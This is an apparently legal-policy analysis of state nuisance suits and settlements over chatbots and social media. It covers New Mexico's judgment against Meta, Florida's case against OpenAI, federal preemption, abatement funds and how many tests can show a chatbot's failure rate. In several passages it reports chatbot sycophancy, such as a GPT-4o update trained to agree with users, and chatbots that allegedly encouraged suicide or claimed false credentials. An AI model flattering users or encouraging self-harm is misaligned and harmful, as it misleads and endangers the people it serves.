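| Age checks | Children can enter with a false birthdate | Far, though a check can also deter adults from lawful speech |
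| Engagement prompts | Notifications bring users back late at night | Far |
| Memory | The chatbot stores confidences by default and draws on them to build attachment | Fairly far, because the complaint is about keeping data |
| Persona | The character claims to have feelings or a therapist's license | Close, but false claims about credentials get less protection |
| Sycophancy | The developer trains the model in a way that rewards agreement | Disputed |
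| A particular reply | The chatbot encouraged a suicide | None, if the output is speech at all |

Judge Conway reasoned that even if the boy's conversations harmed him, they were possible only because of the app's alleged design defects. Taken literally, that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about content into one about design, since a book can harm readers only if someone publishes it. A better test is whether the company could fix the problem without changing what the chatbot is allowed to say. For example, it could close children's accounts or stop sending notifications at midnight.

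In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Texas's requirement that pornographic websites verify visitors' ages. A judge might hesitate to extend that ruling to ChatGPT, because adults would have to prove their age before asking about a recipe or an election.

### What the New Mexico judge refused to order

Judge Biedscheid let the nuisance claim go to judgment but was much more cautious about remedies. He agreed with the state that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help make Meta's platforms hard for teenagers to stop using, but he refused to restrict them. He thought an order could conflict with both the First Amendment and Section 230 because of the "direct effect those features have ...". He also worried about restricting only one company in a competitive industry.

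The judge also rejected the state's requests about the recommendation algorithm. He found them vague and said they would probably violate the same two federal protections, because they would change how the platforms displayed content. He did restrict notifications and "like" counts, which he considered least connected to content.

For the features he declined to change, the judge ordered Meta to disclose the risks and pay for education about them. Disclosure orders also raise a free speech question because they compel a company to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts generally allow governments to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. The judge seems to have tried to stay within that rule by asking for a straightforward account of the risks and saying he did not want frightening warnings.

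His order on Meta's AI chatbots is much bolder. Meta must prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with them, and prevent adults from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. Section 230 is a weak objection here because Meta's model writes the replies. But the order restricts conversations by subject, and the judge did not explain how it satisfies the First Amendment.

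The part about minors is easier to defend, at least for sexual talk, because *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) lets states keep sexual material from children even when adults may see it. That case is harder to apply to romantic talk. The part about adults is vulnerable on appeal. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that appeared to show minors but involved no real child. Read literally, the word "discusses" could also stop an adult from telling a chatbot about abuse they suffered as a child.

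### Whether a court could limit sycophancy

A court order limiting a chatbot's sycophancy would avoid some of the objections that protected infinite scroll. Instagram's features arrange other people's posts, so an order restricting those features could affect those people's speech. No third party writes a chatbot's flattery, so Section 230 should not bar the order.

The strength of the First Amendment objection depends on how a judge words the order. An order that OpenAI stop its model from agreeing with users who think their families are plotting against them would regulate speech by subject and viewpoint. An order about training would be less vulnerable to this objection. OpenAI attributed its flattering GPT-4o update partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A court could require the company to limit such signals or to test each model for sycophancy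 before release. The purpose would still be to change what the model says, though, and a judge as cautious as Biedscheid might object to that.

Justice Barrett's reasoning helps the states here. A model that tells each user whatever the user wants to hear resembles her example of an algorithm that expresses nobody's choice. A developer that deliberately trains its model to hold certain values has a stronger claim to expression than one whose model learned to flatter by accident. But adults may want to read even accidental flattery, and readers have their own right to receive speech. A limit that applied only to minors, or to users who show signs of crisis, would therefore have a better chance of being upheld than one that applied to everybody.

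### Children's privacy law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) created a different problem in New Mexico. It bars online services from knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13 without notifying the parents and getting their consent. Under federal rules, collection includes asking a child for data and passively tracking the child online.

Judge Biedscheid called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents, but he concluded that he could not order Meta to request personal data from children or track them, even to find out how old they were. Early in 2026 the Federal Trade Commission had said that, in certain instances, it would not enforce the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) against services that collect data to determine a user's age. The judge gave that policy little weight because the agency could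 reverse it and the rule itself had not changed. COPPA also limits the data that Meta can use to train software to recognize young children. The judge adopted Meta's own proposals on age, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient".

Chatbot developers could raise the same objection. A court could reduce the problem by ordering a developer to treat users of uncertain age as minors until they prove otherwise, as the New Mexico judge required of Meta. Children would stay in the restricted version without having to provide anything more. Adults whose age is uncertain would have to prove it to leave that version, and some will object on free speech or privacy grounds.

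COPPA bars states from imposing inconsistent liability, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* (2023) that state claims that parallel COPPA's requirements can proceed. Under that reasoning, Florida could pursue its allegations about children's data as long as it does not ask OpenAI to do something the federal rule forbids.

### Attempts to override state AI law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. President Trump has tried to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge those laws in court, for example as burdens on interstate commerce. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and put some states' federal broadband funding at risk. The Justice Department created the task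 force in January 2026.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one does not bind a judge in Florida. It targets state legislation about AI, while public nuisance is a general claim that existed centuries before computers. The task force could file a brief supporting OpenAI, but Florida's nuisance count does not rely on an AI statute that the task force could challenge. The order also asked for a proposal to Congress that would leave state child-safety protections in place. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. A limit on sycophancy would be an odd target for that policy, since flattery tends to make a model less truthful.

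Congress has more power, and its members have made several attempts:

| Proposal | What it would do to state law | What it offers in return |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Stop states from enforcing AI laws for 10 years | Nothing comparable; Congress removed the provision |
| House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June 2026 | Block state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Twice-yearly audits of large developers |
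| White House offer, June 2026 | Block state AI laws | Federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override state AI laws | A duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models |

Republicans revived the idea of a moratorium in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). Days later the White House offered a trade involving state AI preemption (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*), and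 free speech groups objected. Senate negotiators also had a plan, which would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it, according to McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*). None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

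Whether such a law would stop a nuisance suit depends on its wording. Eric Goldman made this point about the 2025 proposal in a post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The Supreme Court has read similar clauses in opposite ways. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from federal standards. The Court held that a widower could still sue an engine maker under common law for leaving off a propeller guard. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the federal statute barred state "requirements" for medical devices that differed from federal ones, and the Court held that these included common-law duties.

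The 2025 moratorium covered "any law or regulation" that restricted AI, wording close to that of the boating statute. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes a phrase from the House draft that seems narrower still. California's nuisance provisions date from 1872, so it is difficult to argue that they target AI models. Kentucky's case against Character Technologies should be fairly safe for the same reason, because the attorney general relies on the state's general consumer protection and data protection statutes, according to WNKY's *AG Coleman sues AI chatbot company in relation to child safety*.

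A developer would argue that a judge who orders it to retrain a model is regulating development, whatever law the judge applies. That argument would be strongest against California, whose nuisance suit is about how OpenAI tested its agents before release. Florida could try to avoid the argument by focusing on how OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public, and on age limits, notifications and warnings. Florida would be more vulnerable to it if the state asked for changes to the training that produces sycophancy.

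The Senate plan could help or hurt the states' lawsuits. If Congress created a federal duty of care and preserved state common-law claims, an attorney general could cite a breach as evidence that a developer had acted unreasonably. If Congress made the federal duty exclusive, Florida would probably lose its nuisance count, and the states that relied on consumer protection statutes would have to argue over whether those statutes counted as AI laws.

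## What a court can order a developer to do and pay

If a state proves a nuisance and gets past the federal limits, a court can order abatement. This can include changes to a chatbot and money to repair the harm, but it isn't a punishment. No court has yet decided a nuisance claim about AI companions. The best guide to what a judge might order is New Mexico's judgment against Meta, which includes a short passage on Meta's own chatbots.

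### Abatement, damages and penalties

News reports often confuse abatement funds with fines. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, wrote that Judge Bryan Biedscheid had fined the company $567 million. That money is an abatement fund, which the state can spend only on harm that continues or is highly likely to follow. The fine was the jury's $375 million penalty, which punished Meta for having deceived users.

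Damages compensate a plaintiff for a loss it has already suffered. A county that spent $2 million on school counselors last year because of a nuisance would seek that money as damages and the cost of next year's counselors as abatement. In *People v. ConAgra*, the lead paint case, the California appeals court held that a public body suing on the public's behalf can't recover money it has already spent on the problem. Florida wants OpenAI to pay the economic costs of the alleged nuisance, so under California's rule Florida would have to separate past costs from future ones.

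Damages and abatement require different proof. New Mexico's nuisance statute provides for abatement and does not mention damages. In a 2004 case against General Electric over polluted groundwater, a federal court held that under the common law the state could win damages only for a loss of its own, beyond the injury to the public. To win abatement, the state must show that the harm is continuing or highly probable. New Mexico's supreme court held in 1934 that a permanent injunction was inappropriate for dangers that were "doubtful, eventual, or contingent".

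Because developers often replace their models, the requirement that harm be continuing can limit what a court orders. A judge can't usefully order OpenAI to fix GPT-4o, which the company no longer offers in ChatGPT. A state could still ask the court to order treatment for people GPT-4o harmed, or changes to a later model that behaves the same way.

Penalties can far exceed the cost of repairing the harm. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the $25 billion penalty in New Mexico's separate privacy case grows by 15% a year until Meta pays. The increase is about $3.75 billion a year, more than six times the abatement fund.

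The type of remedy also matters if the developer is bankrupt, as Character.AI is. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the US Supreme Court treated a polluter's duty to clean up a waste site as a debt that bankruptcy could cancel, because the state had taken over the site and wanted only money from him. Character.AI's creditors could make the same argument about a payment into a fund. That argument would be much harder to make about an order to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, because paying money would not satisfy the order.

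### Whether a fund can pay for treatment

Few people dispute that obeying an injunction can cost money. In the 1970s, the city of Hobbs, New Mexico, ran its sewage plant so badly that contaminated water formed a mound about two miles across in the water table and moved toward nearby wells. A judge ordered the city to improve its discharge, install new water lines and connect customers for free, and the state's supreme court upheld the order in 1974. People disagree about whether a defendant must also pay for the care of those who are already ill.

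*ConAgra* doesn't settle whether a court can order a developer to pay for treating depressed teenagers. The court approved a fund as a reasonable way to pay for the work in advance, but that work was mainly finding and removing dangerous lead paint, which was itself the nuisance. Treating a teenager's depression would instead address harm the nuisance caused.

In *City of Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen* (2025), Huntington and Cabell County wanted opioid distributors to pay for a plan that included addiction treatment. The trial judge had refused to call this abatement because it dealt with the effects of opioid use instead of the distributors' conduct. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia, held that state law allows a judge to make a defendant pay for efforts to eliminate the harm a nuisance has done to the public, since the purpose of abatement is to repair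 a damaged public right. The ruling is a federal court's interpretation of one state's law, and it did not award any money.

Meta's lawyers took the opposite view at the New Mexico trial, calling the proposed payment "damages masquerading as something else" and saying no court had ever allowed payment for such downstream effects (Top Class Actions, 2026). That claim was too strong, because trial judges in Oklahoma and Ohio had ordered opioid companies to pay for treatment, although both awards were later overturned on appeal. The Oklahoma Supreme Court objected that funding the state's programs would not stop anything Johnson & Johnson was doing.

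*New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta* (Bowling, 2026) reports that Meta, in its written arguments, compared the fund to making a factory that polluted a lake pay for every cancer patient's treatment for 15 years. The company said the proper remedy was to end the pollution. But it had also conceded that a polluter may have to cure existing harm. The judge based his order on that concession, including treatment for current harm but not for harm that might arise later.

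The best argument for including treatment in abatement is that the public injury, such as the strain on emergency rooms, continues until people get care. But nearly every serious injury has continuing effects, so a state could describe almost any claim for medical costs as abatement. A judge would then decide the claim without a jury, which a company facing damages would normally have the right to.

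The argument for making developers of AI companions pay for treatment is stronger when the user is still dependent on the chatbot, because care would help end an ongoing harm. It does little for a family whose child has died. A fund cannot abate their loss, so their claim belongs in a wrongful death suit.

### How the judge arrived at $567 million

On the first day of the nuisance trial, New Mexico sought $3.7 billion from Meta, according to Claims Journal's *New Mexico Seeks $3.7B, Changes to Meta Platforms in Youth Harm Trial* (2026). That was the estimated cost of a full 15-year program. In June the state lowered its request to $953 million as Meta's "equitable share" and offered to return anything left after 15 years. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court reduced the amount further and divided the final sum as follows.

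| Purpose | Sum | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million | 74% |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million | 16% |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million | 6% |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million | 3% |
| Running and evaluating the program | $9 million | 2% |
| Total | $567 million | |

*Shares do not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

Judge Biedscheid cut the program to five years because a 15-year plan "would necessarily involve treating harms beyond those that exist today". He approved funding for clinicians and treatment programs but not for new hospitals or clinics. He also reduced the total because Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and other companies shared responsibility for the harm.

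The judge did not give a percentage for Meta's share. If the state's costs were spread evenly over 15 years, five years of the full program would cost about $1.2 billion, and Meta's payment would be a little under half of that. The state had asked Meta for only about a quarter of the 15-year cost. The judge may have assumed more of the spending comes early, but he didn't show the calculation, and Meta could challenge that omission on appeal.

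Meta had not offered its own division of responsibility, so the judge had to estimate one. A chatbot developer would be wise to present evidence of its share, which could vary greatly depending on whether an expert counts users, hours of conversation or dangerous replies. A general assistant would have a large share of users, while a small companion app whose users stay for hours would have a larger share of the hours than of the users.

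The five-year limit makes sense legally but fits New Mexico's problem poorly. Dana Weiner, the expert who designed the program, said building a lasting workforce would take 15 years. Training a child psychiatrist takes about nine years after college. The fund can pay existing clinicians to provide more care or attract clinicians from other places, but it will run out before it could train many new psychiatrists.

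### What Meta has to change

The order also covers how Facebook and Instagram operate in New Mexico for five years. Its main requirements are:

- *Notifications.* Meta must not send push notifications to users under 18 between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on school days. Messages from people they know and urgent alerts are exempt.
- *Time.* Users under 18 may spend no more than 90 hours a month on the two platforms combined.
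- *Likes.* Meta must hide "like" counts from minors unless a parent agrees to show them.
- *Contact with adults.* Adults can't message a minor they aren't connected to, and Meta can't recommend a minor's account to them.
- *Warnings.* Minors must see a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, and adults at least once a month. New users under 18 must also see a daily information screen for their first 30 days.
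- *Chatbots.* Meta must "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized interactions between its chatbots and users under 18. It must also stop adults from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

The 90-hour monthly limit averages about three hours a day, but a teenager could spend nine hours a day on Instagram for ten days without exceeding it. The limit would still affect the heaviest users. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the top 1% by time spent used Facebook alone for at least 290 minutes a day, or about 145 hours a month.

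Meta had argued at length that teenagers evade its age checks and other protections, yet when the evidence turned to chatbots, it expressed what the judge called "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using them as intended. He reasoned briefly that Meta should expect both malicious and mischievous use. A developer that knows users will try to get around its safeguards can't treat each successful attempt as unexpected, and this reasoning would also apply to OpenAI.

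Many of the requirements came from Meta's own proposals or from protections it had already introduced. The judge barred Meta from weakening them for five years without the state's written agreement or his permission. A similar order could be useful against a developer that has made voluntary promises. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, for example, the attorneys general fear that a buyer will reverse the company's restrictions on minors. Such an order would make those restrictions legally binding without anyone having to design new ones.

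### What the judge refused to order

The state also wanted the court to appoint a child safety monitor, paid for by Meta for at least five years. According to Fortune (2026), the monitor could have investigated Meta's internal systems, received confidential reports from its employees and regularly published findings.

Judge Biedscheid refused the state's request for a monitor because the state had been vague about what the monitor would check and by what standard. He again compared Meta to a polluting factory, where a monitor would normally measure the pollution and report whether it was within acceptable levels. The state's monitor would also have chosen which pollutants to test, set the levels and decided whether the factory should make a different product. Instead, the judge set specific requirements, ordered Meta to file a public report on its compliance twice a year, and said the state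 could come back to court if Meta fell short. He left open appointing a monitor for a particular requirement if it kept causing disputes.

That choice leaves the state relying heavily on what Meta reports. That reliance works well for a notification curfew, which anyone with a teenager's phone can check, but less well for a chatbot, because outsiders see only the conversations that users choose to share.

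The judge was also reluctant to impose changes that Meta's rivals would not have to make. He told the parties he was "not a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one" (Prokop, 2026, *Judge asks New Mexico, Meta to be 'pragmatic' as bench trial ends*). Nearly every platform uses infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms, and he thought restricting them on Meta's platforms alone could damage the company unreasonably, apart from the speech and Section 230 problems. He rejected strict age checks at sign-up for a similar reason, because he expected them to push users toward other platforms. Meta had said it might withdraw Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico.

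The judge held that other companies' conduct did not excuse Meta from liability, but he then let that conduct limit what Meta had to change, and the two decisions are hard to reconcile. The 90-hour cap also binds only Meta, so a teenager who reaches it can open TikTok. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Huamani and Schuettler she was disappointed because the features the judge left alone play a very important role in problematic use. But an order that moves teenagers from one harmful app to another would do very little to abate the nuisance. The New Mexico Department of Justice now wants the legislature to require age verification, which would bind the whole industry.

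OpenAI would argue that lonely users would leave for another chatbot, perhaps one with fewer safeguards. That is a serious objection to limiting conversation time or a warm, friendly persona, since both affect how much people like the product. It is a weak objection to a rule against encouraging suicide, because no developer can reasonably say that it needs dangerous replies to stay competitive. A state could reduce this switching by suing several developers in the same court, but Florida has sued only OpenAI.

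### Illustration: an order for an AI companion

The following invented example shows what an order against the developer of a hosted chatbot could look like. No state has proposed it.

1. *Age checks.* The developer shall treat an account as a minor's if the user gives an age under 18 or the developer's systems estimate one, until the user proves otherwise. A user who disputes the estimate shall receive a decision within seven days.
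2. *Crisis referral.* If a user expresses an intention to die or to injure themselves, the chatbot's next reply shall include the number of a crisis line. The chatbot shall not encourage self-harm or describe methods.
3. *Session limits.* The developer shall pause a minor's session for 15 minutes after each hour of continuous use. The crisis line number and a way to reach help shall stay on the screen during the pause.
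4. *Testing before an update.* Before it offers a new or retrained model in the state, the developer shall run at least 106,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. An independent laboratory shall write the tests and keep them secret. The developer may release the model only if no more than five conversations breach paragraph 2. It may return to an earlier model that passed at any time.
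5. *Incident reports.* Within three days of learning that a user has died or suffered a serious injury after discussing self-harm with the chatbot, the developer shall notify the attorney general. Twice a year it shall publish the number of these reports and the rate of failures in a random sample of real conversations.

The first paragraph follows the New Mexico order, which requires Meta to treat users of uncertain age as minors and let them appeal. It would still miss a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 and writes like an adult.

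To refer users in crisis to help, a developer must first detect them, and detectors raise many false alarms when the thing they look for is rare. OpenAI estimates that 150 in every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. Among those 100,000, a detector that caught 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people who were at risk and almost 1,000 who were not, so only about one alert in eight would be right. Showing someone a crisis line number by mistake does little harm, but calling their parents or the police could do a great deal, so the draft requires only a referral.

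The session limit has the weakest evidence, because the trials of ChatGPT did not establish that longer use causes more harm. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that evidence for any single design feature will be weaker because features cause harm in combination. A judge who requires proof for each paragraph of an order may therefore reject the session limit. A badly written limit could also cut off a suicidal teenager mid-conversation.

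The testing paragraph is meant to address Judge Biedscheid's objections to a monitor. The laboratory would measure one kind of failure against a level the court had already set, and it would have no power to redesign the chatbot. The exception for older models lets a developer act fast when it has to. If an order had forced OpenAI to spend weeks testing a replacement for its flattering GPT-4o update, the worse model would have stayed in use during that time.

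Incident reports have a precedent in drug regulation, where drug makers must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days. If a company has to report only the incidents it learns about, it could avoid reporting by avoiding the information. An order would therefore also need to require a visible way for families to report incidents and a deadline for a person to read those reports. New Mexico's order gives Meta 48 hours to have a person review each report of child sexual exploitation.

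None of the paragraphs deals with sycophancy, which is harder to define as a failure. One possible test is to describe each of a set of quarrels to the chatbot twice, once from each person's side, and count how often it tells both that they are right. That would measure flattery without requiring a judge to decide which opinions the chatbot should hold. But no one knows what rate is harmful, so a court would have little basis for choosing a limit.

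### The trouble with "prohibit and prevent"

Judge Biedscheid rejected the state's requests about Meta's algorithms as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". His order on chatbots only partly meets that standard. It is easy to check whether a notification arrives at midnight, but harder to check whether a chatbot will always refuse a romantic role play. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse nine times and agree on the tenth, even if the teenager types exactly the same thing. Earlier messages also affect the reply, and nobody can test every possible conversation.

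Taken literally, "prevent" means that a single romantic reply to a 17-year-old in five years would breach the order. A judge would probably be more lenient, because many courts accept substantial compliance as a defense to contempt. But then Meta would have to guess how many failures are too many, and the state would have no agreed limit to enforce. It is also unclear whether "romantic" covers a chatbot helping a student write a love scene for a drama class.

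The order's only numerical target for an automated system requires Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over five years. If the rate starts at 40%, the target could be 42% or 45%, depending on whether the judge meant 5% of the starting rate or five percentage points. Another weakness is that Meta measures the starting rate itself. For a chatbot, a fixed limit on failures would be clearer than a required percentage improvement, which would reward a company for starting badly.

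### How many tests are enough

A ceiling requires evidence that the failure rate is below it, and passing every test proves less than people might expect. Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in a fraction *p* of conversations about suicide. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all of *n* tests is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure (0.999^3000). So if a chatbot passes all 3,000, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. More generally, zero failures in *n* tests puts the rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence level, a shortcut called the rule of three.

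A rate just below 0.1% could still be dangerous for a product with a huge number of users. The table assumes a million conversations about suicide a day.

| Tests passed with no failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be much lower. A state's order would cover only its own residents. If the million daily conversations were spread across the United States in proportion to population, Florida, with about 7% of the population, would have about 70,000 of them. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit for Florida would be about 70 failures a day.

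Requiring a perfect score is a poor way to enforce a limit on failures. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of a 0.1% limit, would still fail at least one of 3,000 tests about 45% of the time. A developer could also rerun the tests until it passed by chance. Running more tests and allowing a few failures is fairer. Five failures or fewer in 10,500 tests gives the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and the chatbot with the 0.02% rate would pass about 98% of the time. The illustrative order uses this method with a limit ten times stricter, so it requires 106,000 tests.

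A developer can run 106,000 tests automatically, with one model playing the user and another grading the replies. The grader will make mistakes. If it wrongly marks one good reply in a thousand as dangerous, the tests will produce about 106 false failures, which people will have to check before anyone decides whether the chatbot has passed.

More importantly, the arithmetic applies only if the tests resemble real conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable over long exchanges. A laboratory that tested only short conversations could give an excellent score to a chatbot that fails in long ones. It might also miss a case like Mathias Habib's, in which the alleged harm built up over several sessions. The illustrative order therefore also requires the developer to measure failures in real conversations. If the failure rate in real conversations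 is well above the test result, the state can ask the judge to change the tests.

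## Multistate settlements and how their money is spent

Few state cases against large companies end with a judge's order, as New Mexico's did. Usually several attorneys general negotiate a settlement together, and most of the others then sign it. The opioid companies and Meta settled this way. If states get money for people harmed by AI companions, it will probably be through this kind of settlement.

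### From investigation to judgment

A multistate action normally starts with a joint investigation. A few attorneys general, usually from both political parties, form a committee and use consumer protection statutes to demand documents from the company before suing. They agree to share what they find and keep it confidential. The company may agree to pause the deadline for suing while the two sides talk. In Meta's case, the investigation began in 2021 and 29 states sued in 2023, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026).

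Most attorneys general don't have the staff to fight a large company, so many hire private law firms and pay them a share of whatever the state recovers. If the state loses, it owes the firm no fee. Florida's statute limits the share to 25% of the first $10 million. The rate falls on larger sums, down to 5% of anything above $25 million, and the total fee is capped at $50 million. On a recovery of $500 million, the firm could earn up to $28.5 million, or just under 6%. One firm can represent several states, which spreads the cost of experts and document review. Lawyers paid this way may care more about money than about changes to the product. In the lead paint litigation, California's supreme court allowed such fees in 2010 on condition that government lawyers kept control of the case.

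Each state sues under its own law, and the company defends similar claims in many places. When the company is ready to settle, its lawyers negotiate a national deal with a committee of attorneys general. The deal sets the total sum, the formula for dividing it among the states, and rules for the company's conduct. The formula in the opioid settlements took account of each state's population, addiction, overdose deaths and the quantity of drugs shipped there. Other attorneys general, including those who never sued, then have a few weeks or months to join.

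A company that settles wants as many governments as possible to sign, because each one that signs gives up its claims. In the 2021 opioid settlement, the three distributors guaranteed a state only about 55% of its share. The remaining 45% depended mostly on how many of its cities and counties gave up their claims. A state could earn most of that 45% at once if every important local government signed, or if the legislature passed a law ending their suits, as New York's did. A county that refused to sign could therefore reduce the money its neighbors received.

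Finally, the parties ask a court to enter the agreement as a consent judgment. If the company later breaks the terms, a state can ask the judge to enforce them without starting a new lawsuit. Meta and the states had negotiated for more than two years, but the judge entered their judgment on the day they asked for it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

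The opioid companies pay on different schedules. Walmart agreed to pay most of its money within a year, while Johnson & Johnson has up to nine years, CVS ten, Walgreens 15 and the distributors 18. A settlement paid over many years is worth less than its stated total. If the distributors paid their $21 billion in equal yearly installments, and money earned 5% a year, the deal would be worth about $13.6 billion on the first day.

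The settlements with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson require governments to spend at least 85% of the money on opioid remediation, which includes treatment, prevention and the overdose-reversal drug naloxone. Because reimbursing a county for past programs counts as remediation, the agreements also require that at least 70% of the money go to future remediation.

### What Meta agreed to

Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories signed the main Meta settlement. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, which news reports included in their total of about $18 billion, according to JURIST. Many of the 47 states had never joined the federal lawsuit, though some, such as Massachusetts, had sued Meta in their own courts.

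Meta must pay $12.19 billion of its $17.1 billion settlement over ten years, according to Insurance Journal. It owes the rest only if its main competitors accept similar terms. Some of the restrictions on teenagers also depend on those competitors, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

| Term | From the start | If TikTok, YouTube and Snap adopt equivalent terms |
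|---|---|---|
| Daily time on Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 | Two hours | One hour |
| Overnight block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's total payment | $12.19 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limits. Meta must also mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts from minors, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer teenagers a non-personalized feed. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy.

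Meta pays another $4.9 billion if its competitors join. That may be a fair price for preventing teenagers who reach the limit on Instagram from moving to TikTok. Meta (2026) published its appeal to TikTok and YouTube on the day of the settlement, saying the protections would be truly effective only if they took the same measures. The condition also addresses a concern of the New Mexico judge, who didn't want to impose restrictions on one company that its rivals could ignore.

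*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes three ways to satisfy the condition. Competitors can settle on similar terms, become subject to a law with equivalent rules, or comply voluntarily with verification. The condition can stop being satisfied if a new competitor's app is functionally similar to the existing ones, has at least five million teenage users and holds users for at least 30 minutes a day over four months. An AI companion app probably isn't similar enough to count, however much time teenagers spend on it. ChatGPT would also fail the time test if OpenAI is right that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

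An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, with access to its staff, systems and internal documents. In New Mexico's case, by contrast, the judge refused to appoint a monitor. The auditor's recommendations don't bind Meta, but the company must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

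Critics of the deal mostly object to the features Meta can keep. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* points out that engagement features linked to harm stay on by default, and Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal leaves infinite scroll, among other features, unchanged. Teenagers can switch to the non-personalized feed, but those who most need to are probably the least likely to do so. The time limits are stronger because teenagers can't turn them off.

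Neither the California attorney general's summary nor Bansal and Hendrix's analysis lists any term on Meta's AI chatbots. The order from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court covers them, but only in that state. The other states sued in 2023, before Meta's chatbots had become a serious concern, and settlements tend to address what the complaint alleged. King still thinks the deal puts AI developers "on notice" that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to protect children.

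### The states and school districts outside the deal

The settlement does not change New Mexico's judgment because the state wasn't a party to it. Meta still owes the $942 million unless an appeal succeeds, and the judge's five-year order still applies. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the national terms don't go as far as what his state had already secured (*Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026).

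He is right about chatbots and money. The guaranteed payments are roughly $42 per resident of the places that signed the main deal, or about $59 if the competitors join, compared with about $450 in New Mexico. The comparison is closer on time limits. New Mexico's cap of 90 hours a month is looser than the national limit of two hours a day, but a parent can remove the national limit.

The deal may also make Meta more likely to keep fighting the New Mexico judgment instead of settling. Bansal and Hendrix report that if Meta agrees to stricter terms with any state, all the states in the deal get those terms within 30 days. If that clause applies to agreements with states outside the deal, a concession to New Mexico's two million people would extend to most of the country. Terms ordered by a judge wouldn't extend to other states, because Meta wouldn't have agreed to them.

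Florida stayed out of Meta's settlement with the states because its attorney general thought it was not tough enough, according to *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani). The same attorney general brought the nuisance claim against OpenAI, so a national settlement over chatbots might also not include Florida.

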